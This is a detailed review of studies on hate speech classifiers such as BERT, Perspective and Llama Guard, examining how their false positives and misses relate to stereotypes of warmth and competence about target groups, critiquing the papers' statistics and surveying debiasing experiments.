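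Ambiguous words may be part of the problem, because the embedding has a single vector for "black", whether the word describes people or paint. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) reports that most automatic measures of warmth and competence still rely on word lists. It also introduces human ratings of whole sentences, which could avoid this ambiguity.

### Errors in three trained classifiers

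In the third study, Davani and colleagues trained three classifiers on the Gab corpus: BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and a support vector machine, an older method that here used weighted word counts. They trained each classifier 100 times on a random 80% of the posts and tested it on the other 20%. They used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, to relate the number of errors for each group word to that word's warmth or competence score. A negative coefficient means fewer errors for groups with higher scores.

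| Classifier | Average F1 | False positives: warmth | False positives: competence | False negatives: warmth | False negatives: competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 48.2% | −0.09 | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| RoBERTa | 47.7% | −0.04 | −0.15 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.05 |
| Support vector machine | 35.4% | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.09 |

The classifiers were more likely to flag harmless posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as colder or less competent. All six coefficients for false positives are negative and statistically significant, and competence has the larger coefficient in every model.

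The results for false negatives conflict. BERT and the support vector machine missed more hate when a post mentioned a group with a low competence score, but RoBERTa missed slightly less. Warmth was significantly associated with false negatives only in BERT.

This is the main difference from the preprint, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), which tested only BERT and concluded that both kinds of error were more common for groups stereotyped as cold and incompetent. The published version repeats that conclusion in its summary of the third study but acknowledges in its discussion that false negatives followed no consistent trend. Only BERT missed more hate both against groups stereotyped as cold and against groups stereotyped as incompetent.

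### The size of the effect and the error ratios

Davani and colleagues report that a "one point" increase in a group's competence goes with a 20.3% decrease in BERT's false positives. A one-point increase makes no sense in the original units, because the lowest and highest competence scores are only 0.25 apart. If the coefficient of −0.23 were in those units, moving from the lowest score to the highest would reduce false positives by only about 6%.

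The paper does not state the unit, but the researchers probably standardised the scores first, so that "one point" means one standard deviation, or about 0.04. The preprint gives a standard error of 0.01, which is too small for the original units. The 100 test sets contained about 144,000 mentions of groups, and even if every mention had led to a false positive, the data could not have yielded such a precise estimate in those units. If the scores were standardised, the effect is large, with about four times as many false positives per mention at the bottom of the competence scale as at the top.

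The denominator of the error ratios is unclear too. The paper defines both ratios as errors divided by all posts that mention the group. Yet it interprets BERT's false positive ratio of 1.00 for "bisexual" as meaning that BERT flagged every harmless post with that word, which would be correct only if the denominator were harmless posts. BERT's average ratios, 0.58 for false positives and 0.12 for false negatives, also fit the stated definition badly. If both were shares of all posts, BERT would have misclassified 70% of the posts about the average group, which is worse than random guessing.

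The choice matters because the regressions also count errors per post that mentions a group. An error count of this kind depends on how much of the speech about the group is hateful. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of harmless posts and misses 40% of hateful ones, whichever group they mention:

| | Hateful posts | Harmless posts | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 1,000 posts | 100 | 900 | 90 | 40 |
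| Group B, 1,000 posts | 400 | 600 | 60 | 160 |

This hypothetical classifier treats the groups alike, but for group B it produces a third fewer false positives per post and four times as many false negatives.

In the Gab corpus, posts about groups with low competence scores were more often hateful, so those groups resemble group B. Counting errors per post would make their false positives look less common than they were, so it cannot explain why these groups had more false positives. It would also make misses look more common, which could explain the results for BERT and the support vector machine even if neither model was worse at recognising hate against these groups.

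### Other explanations for the false positives

Classifiers can learn to associate a group with hate even when annotators are unbiased, as Dixon and colleagues found for the word "gay". If Gab users attack some groups more than others, a classifier trained on fair labels could learn a similar association. The groups with low competence scores would then get more false alarms because they are attacked more often. The third study does not control for the share of hateful posts about each group. Adding this share to the regression would be a simple check.

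The amount of training data about each group could also affect the errors. The researchers adjusted the error counts for the number of test posts about each group, but not for the number of training examples. Test predictions ranged from 13 for "non-binary" to 16,155 for "white".

Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the labels, since a classifier that judges a mislabelled post correctly is counted as wrong. The preprint reports that agreement among the corpus's annotators was only 0.23 by Fleiss's kappa, though a measure that adjusts for how rare hate labels are gave 0.67. Annotators disagreed most about the groups with low scores, so the majority label is probably least reliable for those groups.

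The classifiers were weak, and better ones might make different mistakes. An F1 of about 48% is what a classifier gets if roughly half of the posts it flags are harmless and it misses roughly half of the hateful ones. The paper reports a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ for BERT and RoBERTa, which is very low for this kind of training and may have left them undertrained.

The p-values are probably too small. Each post appeared in about 20 of the 100 test sets, and a model that misclassifies a post once is likely to misclassify it again. If the regressions treated these repeated predictions as independent, the true standard errors could be more than four times as large as the estimates. The association between competence and BERT's false positives would probably remain significant after correction, but several of the smaller associations might not.

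Even a reliable correlation would leave untested whether annotators' stereotypes cause classifier errors. The participants in the first study did not label the corpus, and the stereotype scores in the other two studies came from Wikipedia text. A direct test would train the same classifier on two sets of labels for the same posts, one from annotators who see a group as competent and one from annotators who do not, and compare the errors. Davani and colleagues recommend more diverse annotation teams and classifiers that learn from annotators' disagreements. Both may be sensible, but they do not show that either would reduce the false positives.

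### Offensive associations in language models

A classifier could also acquire a bias before it is trained on labelled examples, from the general text used to train the underlying language model. In *SOS*, Elsafoury, Wilson and colleagues (2022) describe one such bias, systematic offensive stereotyping, in which words for marginalised groups are closely associated with profanity. They measured it in 15 sets of word embeddings as the cosine similarity between a group word and the average vector of 279 swear words. In 14 of the 15 sets, the average score was higher for marginalised groups (women, LGBTQ people and non-white ethnicities) than for men, straight people and white ethnicities.

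The researchers then trained hate speech classifiers on each set of embeddings. Classifiers trained on embeddings with stronger offensive stereotyping did not have significantly better or worse F1 scores. However, F1 over a whole test set does not measure whether a classifier treats groups differently.

*Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* (Elsafoury, 2023) addressed that question with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller model related to BERT. The test used 1,638 pairs of short sentences about someone from a named group, with an insulting word in one sentence and a pleasant word in the other. A model's score was the share of pairs in which the insulting word made the rest of the sentence more probable than the pleasant word did, so 0.5 means no preference. For disability, the scores were 0.68 for BERT, 0.67 for ALBERT and 0.54 for RoBERTa. Differences in scores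 between marginalised and other groups were not statistically significant.

Elsafoury concludes that this bias affects fairness in hate speech detection, because models with higher bias scores tended to have larger gaps between groups in false positive rate and AUC. But each correlation is based on only three models, and none is statistically significant, which would require a correlation above 0.99. The gaps are also absolute values, so they do not show which group had more errors. The study therefore does not confirm that groups with unfavourable stereotypes get more false alarms.

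Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Socially Responsible Hate Speech Detection*, tested classifiers on 300 pairs of sentences about gender or race, in English and Portuguese. In each pair, one sentence applies a stereotype to its usual target and the other applies it to a contrasting group. Classifiers sometimes labelled the two differently. One flagged the claim that gay men care about fashion more than anything else, but not the same claim about straight men. Since only the group changes, the word "gay" alone could have caused the flag. The study is therefore another identity-swap test, and it does not compare error rates with groups' warmth or competence.

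Associations with topics may also cause false positives. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) used scenarios written by language models to find which topics the models associate with their mistaken toxicity judgements. Political topics had the strongest association with false positives, and topic stereotypes were sharper in GPT-4 Turbo than in less advanced models. A classifier might therefore flag a harmless post about immigrants because it concerns politics, regardless of how the public views immigrants.

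### Perspective, HateBERT and Llama Guard

Davani and colleagues did not test Perspective API, HateBERT or Llama Guard. The closest system they tested was BERT, which HateBERT is built on, but the training posts and labels were different. Jin and colleagues' GPT-HateCheck results allow a rough comparison, because five of their groups also have embedding scores.

Black people have the lowest competence score of the five groups, followed by gay people and Muslims (tied), immigrants, and women. Perspective's estimated false positive rates fall in much the same order, from 24% for Black people to 3% or less for immigrants and women. With only five groups, this could be a coincidence. HateBERT does not fit the pattern, since it often flagged harmless messages about women, the group with the highest score.

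Disabled people are a harder case for the theory. Perspective seldom flagged harmless text about them, and its main failure was missing hate against them. If a reputation for low competence led to false alarms, Perspective should have flagged a lot of that harmless text, because Americans in surveys tend to see disabled people as warm but not very competent.

The only direct evidence that one of the three systems reflects annotators' beliefs comes from a pilot test by Sap and colleagues. They compared Perspective's toxicity scores for anti-Black posts with annotators' ratings of how racist the posts were. The correlation was 0.29 for annotators with more racist beliefs and 0.17 for the others, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). For posts in African American English, Perspective's scores matched the ratings of white annotators slightly better than those of Black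 annotators, but this difference was not significant either.

Sap and colleagues infer that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts in the same way as annotators with racist beliefs. A correlation cannot establish this, because two sets of scores can rise and fall together whether or not either set is too low. The difference in correlations could also arise if annotators with less racist beliefs gave nearly all the anti-Black posts high ratings, leaving little variation for Perspective's scores to match.

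## Whether errors fall as a message moves away from neutral

Two messages about the same group can express very different stereotypes, such as that immigrants are criminals or that they are slow to learn the language. Jin and colleagues therefore scored each message for warmth and competence and compared these scores with the classifiers' errors. All five classifiers were more accurate on messages far from neutral than on messages close to neutral, whose stereotypes the paper calls mild.

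This pattern is about messages, not demographic groups. It is also unclear whether the scores measure how strong a stereotype is or only how plainly a message states an attitude.

### How each message gets its scores

The scores come from a natural language inference model. It reads a message together with a statement and estimates three probabilities: that the message entails the statement, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. Jin and colleagues tested four statements on every message in GPT-HateCheck. For a message about immigrants, they were:

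1. This message expresses warmth towards immigrants.
2. This message expresses coldness towards immigrants.
3. This message expresses that immigrants are competent.
4. This message expresses that immigrants are incompetent.

The first two statements give the warmth score:

Warmth = P(entails "warmth") + P(contradicts "coldness") − P(contradicts "warmth") − P(entails "coldness")

The other two give the competence score in the same way. Both scores run from −2 to 2, so a message's distance from neutral, √(warmth² + competence²), can't exceed 2.83.

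Suppose the model estimates that a message has a 0.02 probability of entailing warmth, 0.90 of contradicting warmth, 0.85 of entailing coldness and 0.03 of contradicting coldness. Its warmth score is 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.90 − 0.85 = −1.70. If its competence score is −1.00, its distance from neutral is √(2.89 + 1.00) ≈ 1.97.

The paper lists scores for a dozen messages. The table describes eight of them and adds the distances.

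| Message | Warmth | Competence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love and empowerment for women, with a reclaimed slur | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Profane attack on immigrants and their "stupid cultures" | −2.00 | −1.99 | 2.82 |
| Educating women is pointless, as they will never be as smart as men | −1.00 | −2.00 | 2.24 |
| Call for action to keep immigrants out of the country | −1.93 | −1.00 | 2.17 |
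| No woman should be denied education or employment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Question asking whether Black people are naturally more violent | −1.00 | −0.99 | 1.41 |
| Claim that Black people are naturally inclined to violence | −1.00 | −0.46 | 1.10 |
| Women are too emotional and irrational to make good decisions | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

### Valence and distance

The first two messages in the table are almost equally far from neutral but have opposite valence. Most uses of the stereotype content model depend on valence. For instance, according to *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), groups that people see as cold and incompetent are more often both harassed and neglected.

 

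Jin and colleagues' finding concerns only how far a message is from neutral. An extremely unfavourable stereotype is far from neutral, so by their account it should be among the easiest to classify. The finding therefore can't support the claim that unfavourable stereotypes cause errors, which the research on the Gab corpus examined.

Some messages about a group can also be negative on a dimension while others are positive on it. Hateful messages about women average −1.32 on competence, tied with those about disabled people for the lowest of the seven groups, while harmless messages about women average 0.50, the highest. Jin and colleagues call this pattern "push-back", in which harmless messages praise women for the competence that hateful ones deny them.

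### The ten clusters

Jin and colleagues sorted the messages by warmth and competence into ten clusters using k-means, a method that groups nearby points into a chosen number of clusters. They then plotted the distance of each cluster's centre from neutral against the share of its messages that Perspective classified correctly.

Perspective's accuracy rose as messages moved further from neutral, and was particularly low where warmth and competence were both close to zero. HateBERT, ToxDect-roberta and both sizes of Llama Guard 3 showed a similar trend.

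A similar pattern appears across the paper's GPT-4o emotion labels, which give a separate, rough indication of how strongly a message expresses hostility. Perspective correctly classified 86% of the messages expressing disgust and 80% of those expressing anger, but only 71% for disapproval and 55% for annoyance. The larger Llama Guard's accuracy fell in the same order, from 97% to 77%. However, only 47 messages expressed annoyance, and many of those expressing disapproval may be harmless objections to hate, which classifiers often flag by mistake.

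Jin and colleagues describe the correlation as strong, but they calculated it from ten cluster averages, which probably makes the relationship look closer than it is for individual messages. Suppose ten clusters of equal size lie at evenly spaced distances from neutral, and accuracy rises steadily from 70% in the nearest to 97% in the farthest. The correlation between distance and accuracy is 1.00 across the clusters. Across individual messages, the correlation between distance and correct classification is only about 0.23, because most messages are classified correctly at every distance.

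The clusters also mix hateful and harmless messages, so a classifier's accuracy on them does not show which kind of error is more common near neutral. If a classifier is 70% accurate on a cluster of 50 hateful and 50 harmless messages, it may have missed 25 hateful messages and flagged 5 harmless ones, or missed 5 and flagged 25.

The mixture could create part of the trend. Perspective was much more accurate on harmless messages with positive emotion than on hateful messages with negative emotion. A cluster full of praise would therefore tend to have higher accuracy than a cluster full of hate, even if both were equally far from neutral.

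### Why the result does not extend to groups

If mild stereotypes led to errors at the level of groups, classifiers should miss more hate against a group when the hateful messages about it are closer to neutral. Jin and colleagues did not test this, but they published each group's average warmth and competence scores, which allow a rough calculation. The table shows how far the average position of hateful messages about each group is from neutral, next to the recall of two classifiers.

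| Target group | Warmth | Competence | Distance | Recall, Perspective | Recall, Llama Guard 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | −1.12 | −1.32 | 1.73 | 55% | 93% |
| Women | −1.06 | −1.32 | 1.69 | 62% | 83% |
| Gay people | −1.28 | −1.06 | 1.66 | 95% | 99% |
| Black people | −1.11 | −1.19 | 1.63 | 97% | 98% |
| Muslims | −1.18 | −1.11 | 1.62 | 95% | 99% |
| Immigrants | −1.12 | −1.14 | 1.60 | 58% | 79% |
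| Trans people | −1.15 | −1.07 | 1.57 | 85% | 95% |

Messages about disabled people and women are farthest from neutral, yet Perspective missed much of the hate against both groups. Across the seven groups, the correlation between distance from neutral and recall is about −0.44 for Perspective, about −0.04 for the larger Llama Guard, and between −0.28 and −0.63 for the other three classifiers. All five correlations are negative, although the message-level pattern would suggest positive ones.

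Seven groups are too few to settle the question on their own. With that many groups, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant, and the 95% interval for Perspective runs from roughly −0.90 to 0.47. A moderate positive relationship is therefore possible, but these figures are not evidence for one.

The group farthest from neutral is only 0.16 farther than the nearest, on a scale where messages range from 0 to 2.83. If Perspective's recall rose by ten percentage points for each unit of distance, a difference of 0.16 would change it by less than two points. Its recall is 42 points lower for disabled people than for Black people, even though hateful messages about disabled people are farther from neutral.

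Combining warmth and competence into a single distance may also hide a difference between them. Perspective's recall tends to be higher for groups whose hateful messages are colder (correlation 0.59) and lower for groups whose hateful messages deny their competence more strongly (−0.68). Neither correlation is significant, but the pattern is plausible. Recurring phrases about women in GPT-HateCheck include "terrible drivers" and "too emotional and irrational", while those about Muslims include "terrorists" and "a threat". A classifier could easily recognise the phrases about Muslims as hate and miss those about women, even where the inference model places both far from neutral.

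A pattern can hold within every group and still be reversed between groups. In this invented example, the classifier catches strong stereotypes more often than mild ones for both groups:

| | Mild stereotypes caught | Strong stereotypes caught | Share of strong stereotypes | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Group B | 80% | 95% | 40% | 86% |

Group A faces stronger stereotypes on average, but recall is lower for it because the classifier misses a larger share of the hate against it at both levels of strength. Perspective could produce this result if it gave lower scores to any sentence containing the word "women", as it did in the identity-swap test.

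Wang and Song's identity-swap results are more direct evidence that distance from neutral can't explain every gap, because some of their models missed more hate against women even when the wording was otherwise identical.

### What the distance measures

In the stereotype content model, warmth is a trait that people see in a group. The first two statements in Jin and colleagues' test are instead about whether the message expresses warmth or coldness *towards* the group, which is the writer's attitude. Someone who writes that immigrants are friendly but should all leave expresses a warm stereotype and a cold attitude. The competence statements are about the group itself, so the warmth and competence scores measure different kinds of thing.

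This matters because hostility towards a group is close to the definition of hate speech. A very low warmth score means that an inference model rated the message as plainly hostile, so it is unsurprising that hate speech classifiers also make few errors on such messages. The call to keep immigrants out of the country has a distance of 2.17 from neutral, although it attributes no trait to immigrants.

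The scale is also coarse. Jin and colleagues report that the inference model's probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1, so scores on each dimension cluster near whole numbers. A score is near 2 or −2 when the model gives a confident verdict on both of the dimension's statements, and near 1 or −1 when it does so on only one of them. A score near 0 usually means that it gives a confident verdict on neither. Distance from neutral therefore depends largely on how many of the four statements get a confident verdict, which is different from how extreme the stereotype is.

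The claim that women are too irrational to make good decisions is a sweeping insult, but its distance from neutral is only 1.00, less than that of the harmless demand that no woman be denied education. The question about Black people and violence also lies farther from neutral than the flat assertion.

Hugging Face's *Cross-Encoder for Natural Language Inference* documents the scoring model. Its developers trained it on two general collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI, and it was 92% and 90% accurate on their test sets. The page lists no training data about stereotypes or hate speech. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic scoring was imperfect and recommend that experts relabel the messages.

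Human ratings suggest that the task is hard, especially for competence. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* presents 1,633 sentence-target pairs, each rated by four to seven people on a seven-point scale. It splits warmth into trust and sociability. Agreement between raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and only 0.30 for competence. No model in the study gave the exact competence rating more than 36% of the time. The study did not test Jin and colleagues' scoring model, but its results are a reason for caution about competence scores, the scores that place women and disabled people farthest from neutral.

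The human ratings also correlate with sentiment, or how positive or negative a sentence is overall. The correlations were 0.72 for trust, 0.73 for sociability and 0.61 for competence, so distance from neutral may partly measure the strength of sentiment. The overlap is only partial, because people can separate the dimensions when a text does. For example, raters gave a post that called Hillary Clinton a lying, murderous cheat the lowest scores for trust and sociability, but a slightly positive score for competence.

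### Explicit and implicit messages

A simpler explanation for the cluster result is that messages far from neutral are more explicit. The profane attack on immigrants has extreme scores and is unmistakably harmful. The inference model is often less certain about implicit hate, which caused many of the misses in commercial services. If explicitness explains the trend, the finding shows only that classifiers do better on clear messages than on unclear ones.

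Some evidence from the test set supports this explanation. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) found that HateBERT gave hateful sentences an average score of 0.91 in the original HateCheck, where the sentences are much blunter, but 0.77 in the new test set. Many of the messages HateBERT missed contained no slurs or swear words, including one asking why women bother with education and careers when they should be looking for a husband.

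To test whether implicitness was the only problem, the same paper also evaluated the version of HateBERT fine-tuned on ToxiGen. If it was, training on implicit hate should have helped. The fine-tuned version did worse, with an average F1 over the hateful and harmless classes of 0.33, compared with 0.70 for the original, because it labelled most messages harmless.

Explicitness could still explain the cluster trend despite that result. The ToxiGen version also missed most of the hateful statements in the counter-speech test by Gligorić and colleagues, so it seems to flag little text of any kind. Its errors are therefore weak evidence about which kinds of text are hard to classify.

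### Doubtful labels and machine-written messages

Wrong labels also make classifiers appear less accurate, and borderline messages are the most likely to be mislabeled. GPT-HateCheck labels each message by what GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to write. One message labeled hateful claims that trans people will never be truly happy, which could come from someone hostile to trans people or from someone worried about how society treats them.

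Crowd workers checked the labels only for messages about trans people and messages aimed at no protected group. In the final version of the test set, they agreed with about 93% of the intended labels. Suppose the same figure holds for all groups, and half of the doubtful 7% fall in the fifth of messages closest to neutral. About 18% of the labels in that fifth would then be doubtful, and even a classifier that always agreed with the crowd workers would appear only about 82% accurate there.

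The agreement among the five classifiers doesn't remove this doubt, because all five would appear to fail on a mislabelled message if they classified it correctly. Wang and Song found a related effect on HateCheck, where all four of their models got the same item wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. These shared errors were concentrated on abuse of individuals, where the models labelled more messages as hateful than the benchmark did.

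The mild messages tested may also not be typical of mild messages in general, because a filter removed some of those closest to neutral. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 5,874 messages, and a different inference model checked each one against statements such as "That contains hate speech." Only 4,731 passed, and neutral statements about a group were among the five kinds of message that failed most often.

Jin and colleagues ran a small check on real posts from SBIC, the collection drawn from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites. They sampled 200 posts for each of six groups: Asian people, Black people, gay people, Jewish people, Muslims and women. Posts about Jewish people had the lowest average warmth and the highest average competence, a combination typical of antisemitic claims about hidden power. Posts about Black people and women had the lowest competence scores, much as in GPT-HateCheck.

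This check shows that the scoring method gives plausible averages on real posts, but it does not test the cluster result, because the paper reports no classifier accuracy by distance for SBIC. It also suggests that mild messages could be more common outside the test set, since GPT-4o found an emotion towards the group in 59% of the SBIC posts, compared with 97% of the GPT-HateCheck messages. If classifiers do worse near neutral, their accuracy on GPT-HateCheck may overstate their accuracy on real posts.

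No replication of the cluster result appears to have been published. In a talk about the research, *Disentangling Biases in LLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, Jin warned that confounding factors remain even in these very controlled experiments, and suggested focusing on specific combinations of target group and message type.

### A test that would separate the explanations

Jin and colleagues have released their code, so as a first step, other researchers could use the existing data to check whether messages further from neutral are misclassified less often. Doing this separately for hateful and harmless text within each group would show whether the trend consists of misses, false alarms or both. Researchers could rerun HateBERT and Llama Guard at any time, but Perspective only until it closes.

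Reanalysis could not fully separate a strong stereotype from an explicit insult, because the two usually occur together. *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (2024), which introduces a model for scoring how stereotypical a sentence is, finds that hate speech and stereotypes are often strongly correlated. A better test would use sentences written so that stereotype strength and explicit insult vary independently.

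*Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) provides suitable categories. Its annotators record whether hate is explicit separately from whether a message contains a stereotype. They also distinguish claims about most members of a group, claims about all members, and claims that a trait is inborn. Researchers could write templates such as "most [group] are careless with money" and "all [group] are careless with money", each with and without an open insult. They could then insert every group into every template, as HateCheck does, and add harmless sentences that quote or reject the same claims.

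Several people would need to rate each sentence for warmth, competence and hatefulness without seeing the inference model's scores. For severity, the researchers could use the method of *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), which combines annotators' answers into one continuous score, ranging from strong counter-speech to genocidal hate. The score had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of severity. According to *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, annotators answer questions on ten aspects of each comment, and the method corrects for how strict each annotator is.

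For hateful sentences, the analysis could estimate:

Log-odds of a miss = group effect + b₁ × stereotype strength + b₂ × explicitness + b₃ × severity

A negative b₁ would mean that the classifier misses fewer strong stereotypes than mild ones when explicitness and severity are the same. A second equation would do the same for false alarms on harmless sentences. The competing explanations lead to different predictions:

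| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Classifiers overlook mild stereotypes | b₁ stays clearly negative with explicitness and severity in the equation |
| Classifiers overlook implicit hate | b₁ shrinks to about zero, while b₂ is clearly negative |
| Labels near neutral are unreliable | The trend disappears among sentences on which all raters agree |
| The scoring model measures something else | The trend appears with the model's distances but not with human ratings |
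| Classifiers treat groups differently | Group effects remain in sentences that differ only in the identity term |

These explanations can all be partly true, so the size of each effect would matter more than whether it is statistically significant. About 200 independent sentences per condition would usually be enough to detect a fall in recall from 90% to 80%. Versions of the same template are not independent, so the test would need many different claims, not just many groups.

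The inference model should also score the swapped sentences. If it places "all women are careless with money" closer to neutral than the same sentence about Muslims, the distances are biased between groups, and any comparison of groups based on them would be biased too.

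## Experiments that try to close the gaps

Changing a classifier gives better evidence about the causes of unequal errors than comparing error rates across groups does. For example, if removing the effect of a group's name evens out the error rates, the name was part of the cause. Researchers have changed classifiers' scores, training data, size and instructions. Some of these changes helped some groups a lot but often hurt others.

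### Subtracting each group's shift

Jin and colleagues tried to correct the classifier's scores on GPT-HateCheck by subtracting the average shift for each group, as measured in their HateCheck template test. If a message about Muslims scores 0.65 and the classifier's shift for Muslims is +0.13, the corrected score is 0.65 − 0.13 = 0.52. The table shows the effect on Perspective.

| Target group | Recall after correction | Change in points | Precision after correction | Change in points |
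|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 78% | +16 | 95% | −3 |
| Trans people | 82% | −3 | 99% | 0 |
| Gay people | 86% | −9 | 99% | +9 |
| Black people | 84% | −13 | 89% | +5 |
| Disabled people | 75% | +20 | 96% | −2 |
| Muslims | 94% | −1 | 97% | +1 |
| Immigrants | 69% | +11 | 97% | −2 |
| Average | 81% | +3 | 96% | +1 |

The gap in recall between the best and worst groups shrank from 42 points to 25.

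Raising a group's scores always raises its recall, so the better evidence is that precision for women and disabled people hardly fell. The shifts also came from a different set of sentences. Together, these results indicate that part of Perspective's unevenness comes from the names of the groups. The remaining 25 points must have other causes, or one average shift per group is too crude a correction.

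After the correction, the share of hateful messages about Black people that Perspective missed rose from 3% to 16%, but its estimated false positive rate for messages about them fell from about 24% to about 13%. For messages about gay people, the share missed rose from 5% to 14%, and the estimated false positive rate fell from about 22% to 2%.

An operator could apply the correction only to messages about women, disabled people and immigrants. The gap in recall would then be 28 points, almost as narrow as with the full correction, and Perspective would still catch 97% of the hate against Black people. But it would keep flagging more than a fifth of the harmless messages about Black people and gay people.

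HateBERT improved less. Its recall rose from 61% to 73% for disabled people and from 59% to 65% for women, and its average F1 rose by only one point.

### Calibration and scores near 0 or 1

Subtracting each group's shift is equivalent to giving each group its own threshold. A corrected score is above 0.5 exactly when the original score is above 0.5 plus the shift, so a shift of +0.13 for Muslims means a threshold of 0.63 for messages about them. Neither method changes the order in which the classifier ranks messages about the same group.

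The correction barely affected Llama Guard 3, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1. In both model sizes, recall rose by one point for women and immigrants, and the smaller model also gained a point for disabled people. No other group's recall changed. If Llama Guard gives a hateful message a score of 0.01, adding 0.05 or even 0.30 leaves it below the threshold. The same thing happened with ToxDect-roberta, despite its large shifts.

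Jin and colleagues connect this result to calibration, which is how well scores match actual frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the messages it scores near 0.7 are hateful. The researchers sorted scores into 20 ranges, calculated the share of hateful messages in each, and found that Llama Guard 3 and ToxDect-roberta were much worse calibrated than Perspective and HateBERT. Calibration also depends on how common hateful messages are. A score that indicates a 70% chance of hate on a test set where most messages are hateful will indicate a much lower chance on a forum where hate is rare.

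Temperature scaling is a common remedy for overconfident scores. It converts each score to log-odds, divides by a constant called the temperature, and converts the result back. With a temperature of 5, a score of 0.01 becomes about 0.29 and a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.71. Hu fitted a temperature to each of six general language models and reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. None of the models' decisions changed, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5.

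Temperature scaling would spread out Llama Guard's scores enough for group corrections to matter, but would add no information. At a temperature of 5, a threshold of 0.25 on the scaled scores is equivalent to one of about 0.004 on the original scores. Such a low threshold helps only if the hateful messages that Llama Guard misses still score higher than harmless ones. Jin and colleagues do not report how well Llama Guard ranks messages within each group, so their result shows that small corrections fail but does not rule out other group thresholds.

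### Changing the training data

Adjusting scores doesn't change the classifier itself. Dixon and colleagues changed the training data instead, after they found that their classifiers treated "gay" as a sign of toxicity. They added harmless text from Wikipedia articles that contained the terms most associated with toxic comments. This reduced the differences between identity terms on their template-based test sentences without lowering overall accuracy.

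Later tests on real comments were less encouraging. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, trained BERT on Civil Comments with several methods meant to reduce bias. They compared comments that mention Black or white people, women or men, and Christians, Muslims or Jews. Their measure of a gap is:

Gap = Σ |error rate for the group − average error rate of the groups|

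With two groups, this equals the difference between their error rates. With three, it is the sum of three deviations, so the figures for religion can't be compared with the others. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Training data | Misses: race | Misses: gender | Misses: religion | False alarms: race | False alarms: gender | False alarms: religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
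| Unchanged | 10.0 | 12.0 | 30.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Balanced by group | 10.5 | 5.4 | 30.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 11.5 |
| Balanced by group and label | 10.6 | 7.3 | 33.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| With identity-swapped copies | 18.5 | 7.6 | 24.1 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 5.7 |

Balancing by group and label, which the researchers credit to Dixon and colleagues, narrowed the gender gap in misses but not the racial or religious one. No method reduced every gap. The paper does not report each group's own error rates, so it is unclear which group was worse off.

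The identity-swapped copies are the most informative about causes. BERT trained on them almost stopped reacting to racial terms. Replacing one with another changed its score by 0.5 points on average, down from 3.2. Yet the racial gap in misses nearly doubled, from 10.0 to 18.5 points, so the group's name cannot have been the main cause of the gap in these comments. One possible explanation is that hate against one group was harder to recognise from its content, and that BERT had partly made up for this by treating the group's name as a sign of hate.

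Wang and colleagues had more success with a method that penalises BERT during training for relying on identity terms. It estimates how much each identity term contributes to a prediction and adds that amount, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the error that training tries to minimise. This substantially reduced the gaps in misses for race, gender and religion, with little or no loss of accuracy in most cases. However, the researchers chose the strength separately for each fairness measure, so the best results on different measures may come from different models, and an operator has to pick one.

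Small gaps are also hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues ranked their models by the size of the group gaps on a validation set, but the ranking predicted the gaps on the test set no better than chance. The model with the smallest gap in a trial may therefore not have the smallest gap in use. For the same reason, differences of a few points in the table may be noise.

### What ToxDect-roberta's developers changed

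The relabelling behind ToxDect-roberta targeted dialect, so the model's large shifts don't necessarily mean that debiasing fails. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) started with about 86,000 tweets, of which 8,260 were in African American English and labelled toxic. They used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite these 8,260 in English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless too, which they did for 954 tweets. In a sample of 50, the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes.

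The classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in African American English, down from 16.8%. On a separate collection of tweets, the gap between the shares of Black and white authors' tweets that it flagged fell from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. This procedure would not teach a classifier that the words "Black people" are harmless in a standard English sentence. The classifier's large shift for those words shows that correcting for dialect does not correct for target group, but it is not evidence against relabelling in general.

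It is also unclear whether the classifier that Jin and colleagues tested was trained on the new labels. They write that it was, but the model's documentation, Hugging Face's *Toxic language detection*, does not specify the version of the training data.

A different method in the same study did reduce false alarms on identity terms. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on only the third of the tweets that were hardest to learn, on the theory that easy examples teach it shortcuts, such as treating a particular word as a sign of toxicity. The false positive rate on tweets with neutral mentions of minority groups fell from 10.2% to 6.3%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 94%. The classifier was still much more likely to flag tweets by Black authors than tweets by white authors.

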